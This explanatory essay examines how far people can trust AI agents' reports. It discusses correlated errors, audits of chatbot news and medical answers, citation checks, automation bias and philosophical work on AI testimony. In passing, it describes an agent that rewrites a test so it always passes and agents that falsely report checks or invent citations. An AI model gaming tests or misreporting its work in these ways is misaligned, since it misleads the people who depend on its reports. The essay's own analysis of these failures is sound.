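If the manager asks a second accountant and he also thinks Harlow is sound, she will feel more confident. Goldman warns that whether she should depends on how the second accountant reached his view. In Goldman's example, a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes. Even a thousand followers add no support to the guru's opinion, because they would repeat it whether it was true or false. Similarly, hearing a rumour from four people is no better than hearing it from one if all of them just passed it on.

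Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that judging a view by how many people hold it is often a bad idea, but argues that Goldman's principle doesn't hold in general and that his examples are unconvincing. Even the guru example is open to some doubt, because if the followers chose their guru carefully from many candidates, their loyalty is a sign that the guru knows something. But this is evidence about the guru's general reliability, so it doesn't get stronger each time the followers repeat another of the guru's opinions.

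Most real sources are only partly independent of each other. Suppose two sources each answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions and each gets 90% right. If their errors are independent, the second will be wrong on 10 of the 100 questions that the first got wrong. Both are then right on 810 questions and wrong on 10. They agree on these 820 answers, of which 98.8% are right.

Now suppose the second source repeats 60% of the first one's errors, so both give the same wrong answer to 60 questions. The second source's other 40 errors are on questions that the first got right, which leaves 860 that both got right. They agree on 920 answers, and 93.5% of those are right.

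| How the errors overlap | Both right | Both wrong | Disagree | Share of agreed answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 810 | 10 | 180 | 98.8% |
| Second repeats 60% of the first's errors | 860 | 60 | 80 | 93.5% |
| Second copies the first | 900 | 100 | 0 | 90.0% |

When sources tend to make the same mistakes, they agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. If the manager found that two agents hardly ever disagreed, she might conclude that both were excellent, when they might only be making the same mistakes.

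Magnus writes that consulting several chatbots leaves a user little better off than consulting one. This is a little too pessimistic if two chatbots share 60% of their errors. The error rate is then 6.5% among the answers they agree on, compared with 10% for one chatbot alone, and their disagreements expose 40 of the first chatbot's 100 errors. If their errors were independent, the rate among agreed answers would be 1.2%.

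Agreement between sources is stronger evidence when there are many possible wrong answers. If two independent sources were both wrong on 10 out of 1,000 questions about founding years, and each source's wrong answers were spread evenly over ten possible years, they would give the same wrong year only about once. So if the agent and the accountant both answer 1987, the date is very probably right, unless they got it from the same place.

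Current models share some of their errors. In Full Fact's examples, several chatbots gave the same outdated asylum payment and several gave 2022 for the football trophy, perhaps because they learned from or searched many of the same pages. A few examples can't establish how often errors overlap. Neither can the accuracy scores that companies and testers publish, because two models that are each right 90% of the time could share all of their errors or none. To measure the overlap, a tester would have to compare the models' answers question by question.

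In the meantime, the manager should choose a second source that is likely to make different mistakes. An accountant who works from Harlow's filed accounts is a better check on the agent than another agent that searches the same websites. The accountant loses this advantage if she reads the agent's report first.

### How people judge in practice

The consumer organisation Which? surveyed 4,189 UK adults in September 2025. About half of those who used AI trusted its information to a "great" or "reasonable" extent, as did two-thirds of frequent users. Regular use may build trust, or people who trust AI may use it more. About one in five always or often relied on AI for medical advice.

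*Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas, 2025) reviews research on why people believe AI systems, some of which suggests that fluent, authoritative answers make people less watchful for errors. If so, people are relying on the sign of expertise that Magnus considers least informative in a chatbot. According to Computer Weekly, researchers at the Open Data Institute also warn that people follow bad advice from automated systems because they miss signs of an error or think the system's judgment is better than their own.

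People don't always favour machines, though. In the same review, young children tended to trust a human informant over a machine even when the human had been inaccurate. In a study of football linesmen, adults trusted human and robot officials about equally but preferred the humans.

Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas propose that some trust in AI is "deferred trust", meaning that people who distrust other people turn to AI because it seems more neutral or more competent. They gave 55 psychology and nursing students in Colombia 30 situations and asked whether they would turn to an AI chatbot, a voice assistant, a peer such as a friend, an adult or a priest in each. Students chose an adult 35% of the time, AI 28% and a peer 25%. Their choices varied greatly with the type of question, and they chose AI about 74% of the time in one group of nine mostly factual situations, such as finding out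 when the light bulb was invented.

The researchers then tried to predict who would choose AI in three of the situations where it was popular. Students who reported less trust in priests, peers and adults were more likely to choose it, as the theory predicts. But the predictions were weak. Given a student who chose AI and one who didn't, the model gave the first a higher score only 54–63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The study also can't show that distrust of people caused the choices, and the students only said what they would do.

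The title claims more than this evidence supports. On average, the students rated their trust in adults and peers higher than their trust in AI, so being let down by people probably wasn't why most of them turned to AI. For a question like when the light bulb was invented, they may just have thought that a chatbot was more likely to give the right answer.

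## Checking an AI's report

The manager may decide to believe the agent's report on Harlow Valves unless a check finds an error. Verification means checking a statement against evidence that doesn't depend on its source. If she opens the filed accounts and finds a loss of £2.4 million on page 14, she has verified the figure, because the accounts would show the same number whatever the agent had written. Rereading the agent's notes wouldn't verify it, since the agent wrote those too.

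She can only do this if the report contains something definite she can look up. Marchal and colleagues list falsifiability (roughly, whether a claim can be shown to be wrong) as one of three properties an AI agent needs for people to trust its reports. "Harlow is in reasonable health" is hard to prove wrong, whereas she can check "The accounts for last year show a pre-tax loss of £2.4 million on page 14" in two minutes.

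### Why "are you sure?" proves little

A check is useful if it tends to give different results for true and false statements. The easiest check is to ask the agent whether it is sure, but it may say yes whether it is right or wrong. In a made-up example, an agent gets 90% of companies' founding years right and, when asked, stands by 90% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. If it says a company was founded in 1987 and stands by that answer, the chance that the year is correct rises from 90% to only about 91%. Now suppose the manager looks in the company register instead, and the register confirms 99% of correct years and, because of clerical mistakes, 5% of wrong ones. A match raises the chance from 90% to more than 99%.

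Models have failed this test in both directions. In 2023, ChatGPT told the two lawyers that its invented court cases were real. In the study of 33 models on climate science, models often abandoned a correct answer after a mild objection. In each case, the model answered the follow-up using the same weights and the same conversation, which by then included its first answer.

In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the digital literacy expert Mike Caulfield recommends asking a chatbot to take a "second whack" at a question by reviewing and summarising the evidence and sources. He finds that the second answer is usually better. This is his impression rather than a measured result, but it makes sense for a chatbot that can search, because the request may bring new documents into its context.

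### Searching before answering

The agent could have searched for Harlow's founding year instead of recalling it. Searching helps most with facts that the model never learned or that have changed since its training. It can't help with facts that nobody has put online, and the agent may repeat mistakes from the pages it finds.

Deliberate falsehoods are a hard test for chatbots. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread between December 2025 and July 2026. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, and every chatbot pointed out the mistake. On average, the chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time.

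NPR also compared chatbots with ordinary search engines. It counted a chatbot as failing if it didn't challenge the false story in any way, and a search engine as failing if the relevant links on its first page offered only false information. By these measures, chatbots failed less often than search engines, while the AI summaries that appear above search results failed more often than search engines. The comparison is rough because one measure applies to a written answer and the other to a list of links. Google objected that many of the "failed" responses gave useful context and that few people ask such questions.

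Searching can also make a model more willing to answer when it shouldn't. EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) cites NewsGuard's finding that chatbots declined 31% of its questions about false news stories in August 2024 and none in August 2025, after they had started searching the web. NewsGuard blames this for an increase in false answers. An agent that finds a page about a firm with a similar name can use it to write an answer, while an agent without a search tool might have said it didn't know.

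One remedy is to let the model search only documents that someone has vetted. ChatEurope (2026), a news project run by European media organisations, reviewed 16 months of running a chatbot that answers only from its partners' articles. The chatbot had received nearly 89,700 messages. The team had to stop the model using its general knowledge. Their first choice, the fastest model available, left out details from the articles, and a slower model did much better. The chatbot was more likely to use articles from the wrong period when questions were vague, and it couldn't give the personal advice many users wanted because news articles don't contain it. This is the project's own account and gives no error rate, but it suggests that vetting mainly removes errors that come from bad pages, and that the model can still misread or leave out parts of good ones.

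### Three questions about a citation

If the agent cites a source, the manager can check whether the source exists, whether it supports the sentence, and whether it is correct. A citation can pass one of these checks and fail the next. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) has examples of each failure, collected by journalists checking answers about the news.

When asked whether Turkey is in the European Union, ChatGPT linked to a Wikipedia article about the "European Union Enlargement Goals for 2040". Neither the article nor an official EU policy of that name exists, so the link also misled readers about the EU. Anyone who clicked on it would have seen in seconds that the article was missing, and software can test links automatically.

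To check whether a source supports a sentence, a reader has to read the source. Gemini stated that Donald Trump's tariffs on Canada and Mexico covered "certain goods, including fentanyl-related items" and cited the White House. The White House page exists, but it describes the tariffs as a punishment for failing to act against fentanyl trafficking. A reader who only searched the page for the word "fentanyl" would have found it and missed the error.

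In another case, Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's website about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he hadn't. An agent could make the same mistake about Harlow if it found no court judgments against the firm on one website and reported that there were none.

A real source can also support the AI's sentence and still be wrong. Copilot wrote that NATO had 30 members and that Sweden had not yet joined, accurately citing a 2023 story from the Canadian broadcaster CBC. Sweden joined in 2024, bringing the membership to 32. To catch this error, the reader has to notice the story's date or check a newer source. Other sources are unreliable even when new. According to Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026), the press freedom organisation Reporters Without Borders found chatbots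 passing on material from Russian state media that the EU has sanctioned.

Sometimes a user can follow every step of an AI's sourcing and still not learn who first made a claim. In one case, Gemini attributed a claim about Musk to a Wikipedia page without linking to it. The page attributed the claim to "some media outlets" and cited a *Le Monde* article that was behind a paywall.

None of these checks can reveal what a report has left out. If the agent cites page 14 correctly but omits a note on page 31 about a customer who owes Harlow a lot of money, every citation will still pass.

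### Audits of news answers

A study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC is one of the largest audits of AI answers to include sourcing. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 news questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of four AI assistants. They asked each assistant to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Journalists rated 2,709 answers and found that 45% had at least one significant issue, meaning one that could materially mislead the user. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31% of answers, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%.

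The table compares these results with a smaller Polish repeat of the study.

| Assistant | EBU and BBC: any significant issue | EBU and BBC: significant sourcing issue | Polish repeat: any significant error | Polish repeat: significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 57% | gave no sources |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 55% | 38% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | not tested | not tested |
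| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 25% | 17% |
| All | 45% | 31% | 46% | 27% |

Gemini raised the averages in the international study considerably. Without it, about 34% of answers would have had a significant issue and about 18% a significant sourcing issue. The rate of accuracy issues varied much less, between 18% and 22% for all four assistants, so the differences in the table mostly reflect how well the assistants showed their sources.

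Of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with them. In an answer about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity presented a reworded statement from a union leader as a direct quotation and seems to have made up another from the city council. Readers can easily find such errors by searching the cited page for the exact words.

The study tested models that are now old, including GPT-4o in ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Flash in Gemini. The assistants were also improving. In the BBC's part of the study, the share of answers with a significant issue had fallen from 51% to 37% in about six months, although the BBC had used some paid versions in the earlier round and only free ones in the later round. The raters may also have been strict, because they worked for broadcasters who object to AI companies using their work without permission, and they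 were often judging how an assistant had treated their own reporting.

Markowska (2026), in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC*, describes the Polish repeat of the international study. Her employer, a press research company, put 60 questions to each of three assistants and presented the results in January 2026. The overall results look almost identical to the international ones, but the 27% for sourcing problems seems to be an average for ChatGPT and Perplexity only, because Gemini gave no sources. The EBU and the BBC counted an answer without sources as a significant issue. If the Polish researchers had done the same, their figure would have been about 52%.

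Their results by topic may be more useful to the manager. About a third of answers based on national newspapers had a significant error, compared with 60% of those based on specialist magazines about subjects such as health, building and gardening. Each type of publication had only about 45 answers on average, so these figures are rough. But questions about a valve maker's accounts are probably more like the questions about specialist magazines.

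Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the EBU was still using its 2025 figures to argue for stricter rules. Someone who quotes 45% as the error rate of today's assistants would be relying on a real source that supports the number but is out of date, which is the mistake Copilot made about NATO.

The 45% is a share of whole answers, so it also can't be compared directly with the 8% of individual quotations in medical papers that Baethge and Jergas found to be seriously wrong. The two figures don't show that scientists are more than five times as careful. If each quotation has an independent 8% chance of being seriously wrong, a text with ten of them has a 57% chance of containing at least one serious error. To compare the two fairly, someone would have to count the claims in the assistants' answers.

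### Audits of medical answers

In April 2026, the journal *BMJ Open* published an audit by Nicholas Tiller and colleagues of 250 medical answers from five chatbots. Each chatbot answered 50 questions, divided equally between cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts rated the answers, according to HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026). They judged 49.6% to be problematic, with 30% somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic. An answer was problematic if someone who followed it without professional guidance could plausibly choose an ineffective treatment or come to harm.

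The researchers also asked the chatbots for scientific references. These were on average only 40% complete, and no chatbot produced a fully accurate list, according to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*.

The researchers tested chatbots from February 2025 and wrote their questions to push them towards bad advice, so a headline like "chatbots get half of medical questions wrong" would be misleading. One question, for example, asked which alternative therapies are better than chemotherapy, when none are. Of the 49 highly problematic answers, 40 were responses to open-ended prompts, which typically asked for a list. The researchers acknowledge that their approach may have overstated how common such answers are in ordinary use.

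Coverage of this audit includes a source that may itself be wrong. BMJ Group, the journal's publisher, states that 29 of Grok's 50 answers (58%) were highly problematic. LBC's *AI chatbots often ‘hallucinate’ and give inaccurate medical information, study says* gives 58% as the share of Grok's answers that were problematic to any degree. If the publisher were right, Grok would have produced 29 of the 49 highly problematic answers and the other four chatbots only 20 between them. That is hard to reconcile with the publisher's own statement that the chatbots didn't differ significantly in quality, so LBC's version is probably correct. An agent that copied the publisher's figure and linked to its press release would have cited a real source that supports its sentence, but the figure would probably be wrong.

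Newer chatbots did better on a more ordinary topic. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* tested four of them on a wrist injury and found inaccurate or misleading statements in 8 of 44 answers, none potentially harmful. All eight answers came from Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash. ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity had none, but each gave only 11 answers, so their true error rates could be as high as about 24%.

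References seem to have improved less. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* found that, in answers about this common skin condition, the share of made-up references ranged from 18.2% to 50.0% for ChatGPT-5.2 and from 10.0% to 58.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions, which avoids inventing them but leaves the reader with nothing to look up. An agent that copies its references from pages it has opened should invent far fewer, though it can still misreport what those pages contain.

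### A second model as checker

Opening 40 sources takes a person most of a day, so a reader may want to give the job to another model. A second model can judge whether each cited page supports the sentence that cites it, provided it receives the pages along with the sentences. With only the report, it has to judge whether the claims sound right based on what it learned in training, and it may share the first model's mistakes.

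Even a good checker raises many false alarms when most claims are true. Suppose a report contains 100 claims, two of them false. A checker that catches 80% of false claims and wrongly flags 5% of true ones will, on average, flag 1.6 false claims and 4.9 true ones. Only about a quarter of its flags are real errors. The manager would be unwise to delete everything it flags, but she has only six or seven claims to look up instead of 100. If she looks them up carefully, the expected number of errors left in the report falls from 2 to 0.4.

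This type of checker is best at finding sentences that go beyond their sources. It can't detect that a source is out of date unless it also has a newer one, and it will rarely catch an omission if it reads only the pages the agent cited. Someone also needs to check its output for errors. For example, the automatic judge that Min and Chen used on agents' summaries tended to miss sources that did exist.

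### Training data, reruns and human checks

When a model recalls a fact without searching, the reader has no cited page to check. Researchers can instead search the training data for passages that match the model's words. The Allen Institute for AI offers a tool called OLMoTrace that does this for its OLMo models, whose training data is public. A match can show where a quotation or an odd phrase probably came from, and the reader can then judge that document. But a match doesn't prove that the model drew on that passage, and a popular falsehood will match many pages. The lack of a match proves little, because the model may have put the fact in its own words. Most companies also keep their training data private, so outsiders can't trace facts this way with most commercial models.

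Rerunning the work is a good way to check claims about calculations and actions. The manager can repeat a sum, run the agent's program again or send the same query to the register. This exposes arithmetic slips and invented results, but not a mistake in the method, because the same method gives the same wrong result. When Gemini miscounted the migrants who had crossed in small boats, its subtraction was correct, so repeating it would not have revealed the error. Likewise, if a programming agent has rewritten a test so that it always passes, the test will pass again when the manager runs it.

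A better check is to derive the result from different figures. Harlow's loss should roughly match the fall in its reserves over the year, after allowing for tax and dividends. If the two figures agree, the agent probably didn't misread a digit, because it would have had to make a matching mistake elsewhere in the accounts.

A knowledgeable person can notice what is missing from a report, which none of the other checks do well. An accountant who knows that suppliers often fail when one big customer stops paying will look for such a customer even if the agent didn't mention one. But review by a person is slow and expensive, and people miss things. For example, seriously wrong quotations appear in medical journals even though authors and editors could have checked them. Marchal and colleagues worry that AI agents may one day produce so much new knowledge that critical review by people becomes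 obsolete.

### Why long reports are hard to check

Suppose a report on Harlow contains 40 claims, and each has a 98% chance of being true. If errors occur independently, the chance that all 40 are true is 0.98^40, or about 45%. The manager could reasonably trust any single claim, but the report probably contains at least one mistake. For the whole report to have a 90% chance of being free of errors, each claim would need about a 99.7% chance of being true.

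Errors in real reports often cluster. If the agent has mistaken the parent company for the supplier, ten figures may be wrong at once. At the same average reliability, clustering makes an entirely correct report more likely, but it also makes the bad reports much worse.

A spot check can easily miss a false claim. If exactly one of the 40 claims is false and the manager looks up ten at random, she has a 25% chance of finding it. Looking up all 40 at ten minutes each would take six hours and 40 minutes, which she could have spent vetting the supplier herself. She does better to identify the claims her decision depends on and check those. If she would sign the contract whether Harlow was founded in 1987 or 1978, she doesn't need to check the founding year.

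### When a check pays for itself

A simple rule makes this more precise. A check is worth making when

chance of error × loss if the error stands × chance that the check catches it > cost of the check

Suppose a false claim would cost the manager £1,000, a check costs £20 of her time, and the check catches 80% of errors. If the agent is right 95% of the time on this kind of claim, the check saves her an average of 0.05 × £1,000 × 0.8, or £40, so she should make it. If the agent is right 99% of the time, the check saves her an average of only £8, so she should skip it. The check breaks even when the agent is right 97.5% of the time.

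The rule often gives low priority to the claims that look most doubtful. The founding year may have a 30% chance of being wrong, but if the mistake would cost only £10, checking it saves £2.40 on average. The claim that Harlow is properly registered may be 99% reliable, but if she could lose a £50,000 deposit to a company that no longer exists, checking it saves £400 on average. She should look up the register entry and ignore the date, although the date is 30 times as likely to be wrong.

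The rule also shows when to stop checking. At 95% reliability, a claim that has passed an 80% check has only about a 1% chance of being wrong. A second check of the same quality would save about £8 and cost £20, so it isn't worth making. This assumes the two checks are independent, and if they would miss the same errors, the second is worth even less.

This depends on numbers the manager usually has to guess. She may have no reliability figure for questions like hers, and she is even less likely to know what share of errors her check catches. If her guesses put a claim close to the break-even point, the rule doesn't help her much.

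It also averages losses. A firm that can absorb an occasional £1,000 mistake can reasonably skip checks that cost more than they save on average. But if a mistake would bankrupt the firm, there would be no later successes to make up for it, so the manager might sensibly pay more than the average saving to avoid it. If a mistake would mostly hurt other people, such as customers who get faulty valves, she has to include their losses as well as her own.

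Checking has benefits and drawbacks that the rule leaves out. Every check adds to her record of how often the agent is right, which helps her decide what to check next month. A few random checks may therefore be worth making even if none would be worthwhile on its own. One check can also cover several claims if they all come from the same page. But a check can raise a false alarm and lead her to reject a good supplier, and catching an error is only useful if she does it before she signs.

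### Whether people check

Surveys suggest that many people rarely open the sources that chatbots give them. According to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*, the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey found that 4% of respondents always or often click through from chatbots to the original sources, compared with 19% for search engines. But the 4% is a share of all respondents in 27 markets, and only about 10% of people in the wider survey used chatbots for news each week, so the share among chatbot users must be higher.

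Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. Some of them may click to read more rather than to check the answer. Other people use chatbots to check whether a news source is reliable, which was one of the most common uses of chatbots for news in the Reuters Institute's survey, at 33%.

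People have less reason to check an answer they already trust. In 2025, the BBC found that just over a third of UK adults, and almost half of those under 35, completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately, according to the EBU and BBC study.

Even people whose job is to watch a machine tend to check it too little. Psychologists use the term automation bias for following a machine despite contrary evidence, or missing a problem because the machine didn't flag it. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and two colleagues, people did a simulated flight task, some of them with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid missed events it didn't flag, and followed its wrong advice when it contradicted their training and completely reliable instruments. People without the aid did better on the monitoring part of the task.

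The aid in that experiment was far simpler than a language model, but the International AI Safety Report 2026, a review by a large group of experts, cites early signs that relying on current AI tools also encourages automation bias. How the checking job is designed seems to matter. In a 2025 experiment by Jacob Beck and colleagues, 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggestions in a labelling task. When they had to correct each error they flagged, they accepted more wrong suggestions. People who were sceptical of AI found more of the errors than people who liked it.

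If a manager asks an accountant to rewrite every faulty line in an AI agent's report, the manager may hear about fewer faults than if the accountant only had to mark them. Rewriting adds to the work of checking the report against the accounts, and the accountant can avoid rewriting a line by deciding that it is probably fine.

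## Who answers for a false report, and what trust is owed

Suppose the manager skips the check, pays a £50,000 deposit and then learns that Harlow Valves ceased to exist months ago. If the accountant had told her that the firm was registered, she could demand an explanation, complain to the accountant's professional body and perhaps sue. She can't do any of this to an AI agent, which is a problem if she wants her money back, and some philosophers think it is also a problem when she is deciding what to believe.

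### The testimony gap

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, start from the philosopher Robert Brandom's view that asserting something is an action that commits the speaker to defending the claim with reasons and accepting what follows from it. Someone who says that an object is made wholly of copper has to accept that it conducts electricity. An assertion can also commit the speaker to acting. In one of Brandom's examples, a two-year-old walks into a room and confidently announces that the house is on fire, but doesn't try to grab a favourite toy and flee. The child has produced the sentence without grasping what it commits a speaker to.

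The next step in Sparrow and Flenady's argument is that nobody can hold a machine morally responsible for what it does. They think responsibility makes sense only for a being that could feel remorse and that others could punish, and that people recognise remorse through faces and voices of a kind machines don't have. They admit that this explanation is controversial, but their argument needs only the claim that machines can't be held responsible, which they describe as close to a consensus among people who write about the ethics of AI.

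If both steps are right, a machine can't assert or testify. Sparrow and Flenady conclude that its outputs, taken by themselves, give people "no reason for belief or action". The outputs are worthless as evidence unless a person vouches for the machine and accepts responsibility for what it produces. They call this the testimony gap. People seldom notice it because someone, such as a manufacturer or a regulator, has usually vouched for a machine before people use it.

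The premises are plausible, but they don't support a conclusion this strong, as another of Brandom's examples shows. A parrot that reliably squawks "That is red!" at red things isn't asserting anything, but a listener can still infer that something red is nearby, as she could from a photocell. Sparrow and Flenady compare AI outputs to these squawks, and accept that a person may watch a machine's outputs over time, conclude that they track the facts and form beliefs on that basis. An output can therefore be evidence before anyone vouches for it. Álvarez and Espinosa (2024), in *El valor de las creencias testimoniales ante los quasi-testimonios*, mention a boy with chronic pain who had seen 17 doctors. He got an accurate diagnosis only after his mother entered his medical records into ChatGPT. Nobody had vouched for that answer, but it seems to have given her at least a reason to look into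 the condition.

The argument is more convincing about the person who passes the output on. If the manager tells her board that Harlow is registered and it isn't, "the AI said so" may excuse her, but it doesn't justify the claim. To justify it, she would need reason to think the agent is reliable on such questions. It may be enough that someone whose judgment her peers respect has watched the agent perform well over time. Sparrow and Flenady don't require her to be able to explain how it works.

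They also warn that the wrong person may be held responsible. A company could require a junior clerk to sign every report its agents write, even though the clerk cannot check them. The company would then have someone to blame, but this would be unfair to the clerk, and readers could not tell from the signature whether the reports were true.

### Text that nobody stands behind

In *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, a post on the forum LessWrong, TsviBT (2025) makes a related argument about people who publish text written by a language model. TsviBT argues that people who assert something should stake some of their reputation on it. Listeners keep a rough record of who has been right about what, ask follow-up questions and trace claims back to their origin. If Bob and Carol each accuse Alice of dishonesty, it matters whether both are only repeating what Eve told them. Readers can't trace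 the claims in a model's text this way, and the text has no author whose record suffers if it is wrong.

Readers immediately disputed parts of this. The post denies that any mind behind the text investigates or corrects itself, and one commenter replied that GPT-5 could already write code, look up information and fix its own mistakes during a task. The post's main recommendation still holds. TsviBT adds that even if models turn out to have minds, their text isn't the testimony of the person who posts it. Another commenter reaches a similar conclusion without any theory of AI by comparing the model to a ghostwriter. People are responsible for words they put their names to, even if someone else wrote them and they hardly read them.

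A third commenter imagines two posts. One contains a 2,000-digit number that anyone can verify disproves the Collatz conjecture, a famous unproved claim about whole numbers. The other contains Vietnam veterans' first-person accounts of human rights abuses. If a language model turns out to have written both posts, the number keeps its value but the accounts are worthless.

The supplier's loss is like the number, because the manager can settle it by looking at page 14 of the accounts. "I have checked the register" is more like the veterans' testimony, since it reports what the speaker did. But the manager can check that claim against the agent's log, and so depends less on the agent's word than a historian does on a veteran's.

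### Believing a source that nobody can blame

People reasonably believe thermometer readings, though a thermometer can't take responsibility for anything. Reliabilists, who hold that a belief is justified if a dependable process produced it, can accept both of Sparrow and Flenady's premises and deny that the conclusion follows. An agent might be unable to testify and still give the manager a good reason to believe that Harlow made a loss. This reply succeeds about belief, and most of it is already conceded in the parrot example.

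Reliabilism is hard for the manager to apply because an agent, unlike a thermometer, reports many kinds of facts. The founding year belongs to three overlapping categories, which are the agent's statements, the dates it recalls, and the dates it recalls for small manufacturers. The agent might be right 95% of the time in the broadest category and 40% of the time in the narrowest. Reliabilism alone doesn't settle which figure applies. She should probably use the narrowest category for which she has enough data.

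Nor does reliability provide anyone to blame. As Álvarez and Espinosa point out, a driver has no grounds for reproaching a broken speedometer.

People treat chatbots as more than instruments like thermometers. In *The Inconsistency Critique*, Petruzella (2025) observes that users argue with chatbots, accept their corrections as meaningful and get frustrated when they are evasive. He argues that this behavior commits users to having a principled reason before they dismiss a whole category of a model's statements. He is mainly concerned with what models write about their inner states. Treating chatbots this way is less justified for facts about suppliers, because models often back down from correct answers, and a user who takes a retraction seriously may swap a true belief for a false one.

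In *Learning from Words* (2008), the philosopher Jennifer Lackey describes a schoolteacher who rejects evolution on religious grounds but teaches it accurately because her job requires it. Her pupils come to know facts that she doesn't believe. Lackey concludes that listeners learn from what speakers say, and that the reliability of the words is what counts. If she is right, an agent's lack of beliefs doesn't prevent people from learning from it.

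However, the teacher is still answerable, since the school can dismiss her for teaching nonsense. The example shows that a speaker doesn't need to believe what she says, but not that nobody needs to be responsible for it. Lackey herself doesn't extend the idea of testimony to machines. Under her definition, a communication can count as testimony if a hearer reasonably takes it to convey information, and an AI agent's report could easily meet that condition. But Freiman (2024) points out in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* that Lackey also holds that testimonial beliefs come from persons, who have intentions, desires and motives.

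Freiman's solution is a separate category, "AI-testimony", with three conditions:

- The output states a proposition, or the hearer can infer one from it.
- An AI system generated it and an algorithm delivered it, with no other human directly involved.
- The hearer experiences it much as she would experience a person's testimony.

A recorded announcement at a railway station doesn't meet the second condition, because a person composed the message. Freiman accepts that machines have no intentions and can't bear responsibility, but he rejects the assumption that knowledge from speech-like output has to fit a theory designed for human speakers.

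The category is useful as a label, but his account of how it yields knowledge has a serious flaw. Under his definition, the hearer gains knowledge whenever the output meets the three conditions and is true, even if the system is unreliable. An agent that guessed 1987 and happened to be right would give the manager knowledge of the founding year, though she would have been just as confident if it had guessed 1978. Adding a reliability condition would fix this, but then reliability, not the new category, would explain why the hearer has knowledge.

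Freiman leaves open how to divide responsibility among the people behind a system, a difficulty philosophers call the problem of many hands. A false report of "register checked" might result from how the developer trained the model, a software company's instructions for summarising and the manager's vague request, and each of the three parties could reasonably blame the other two.

Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, doubts that new categories help much. In his example, a student generates several essays on the collapse of the Soviet Union and hands one in. Her professor realises that a model wrote it but still learns something about Soviet media. Because the student chose the essay, it may not count as AI-testimony, although it looks like an important case.

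Bell accepts, at least for now, that AI systems don't testify. He proposes reasoning about them as if they did, much as scientists use a model of one thing to study another. This works if the human and the machine share the features that matter to the question and no known difference undermines the comparison. For example, a track record helps a layperson choose between two accountants because it is evidence of which one is more likely to be right, and it helps her choose between two AI agents for the same reason.

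His method doesn't contradict Sparrow and Flenady's premises, and it can't resolve their question about responsibility. Bell himself lists sincerity, vulnerability to the consequences of one's statements and being a proper target of resentment among the differences between people and AI systems, and these are the features that make a person answerable. They also matter to the line about the register, since the manager believes the accountant partly because a lie could end her career.

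The method is more helpful on when to defer. Bell discusses Amber Ross's adaptation of Hardwig's conditions for relying on experts. Ross would allow relying on an AI system whose workings nobody can follow only if neither people nor more transparent systems have done the task on the same scale, transparent systems can't do it in practice, and nobody could explain the system's workings in the time available. Looking up one supplier fails this test because the manager can do it herself, but screening 50,000 suppliers overnight might pass.

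### Four rules applied to one report

These disputes suggest different rules for deciding when to believe a report. The table shows how four of these rules apply to the agent's three statements, and how they apply when the accountant makes the same statements.

| Rule | "Founded in 1987" | "The accounts show a loss" | "I have checked the register" | The same claims from the accountant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
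| Believe by default | Accepts what may be a guess | Accepts a figure that is probably right | Accepts a claim that may hide a failed check | Accepts all three, with better reason |
| Believe on a measured record | Needs an error rate for small firms' dates | Needs an error rate for figures carried through notes | Needs a rate of false claims to have checked | Hardly anyone has such figures for one accountant |
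| Believe after checking | Look up the date | Open page 14 | Read the log | The same, but she leaves no complete log |
| Believe if someone vouches | A careful firm would refuse | A firm could agree after testing | A firm could agree if software records each check | She vouches by signing her report |

We have better reason to believe people by default than to believe agents by default. Álvarez and Espinosa describe Paul Faulkner's theory, in which a listener expects a speaker to be honest partly because the speaker can see that the listener depends on her. Social norms support this expectation, since someone caught lying loses credibility and many of its benefits. Nothing similar supports believing the agent when it gives the date as 1987. Anyone who knows how often models guess also has reason to doubt an obscure date from one.

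A reliabilist would naturally require a measured record of accuracy, which is easier to get for machines than for people. A company can test an agent on 300 founding years overnight, but no accountant would sit through the same test. If the manager demanded error rates from everyone, she would have to stop believing almost all the people she works with. An agent's record, however, can become outdated when the developer changes the model, and published tests rarely cover the claim she most needs to judge.

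If the manager believes only what she has checked, she is no longer taking anyone's word. That rule is sensible for the registration of a firm about to receive £50,000, but as a general policy it would end the reliance on others that Hardwig thought unavoidable. The rule suits an agent's claim to have consulted the register better than an accountant's, because a well-designed agent leaves a record of the request and the reply, while the accountant's memory may be the only evidence unless she saved a copy of the entry.

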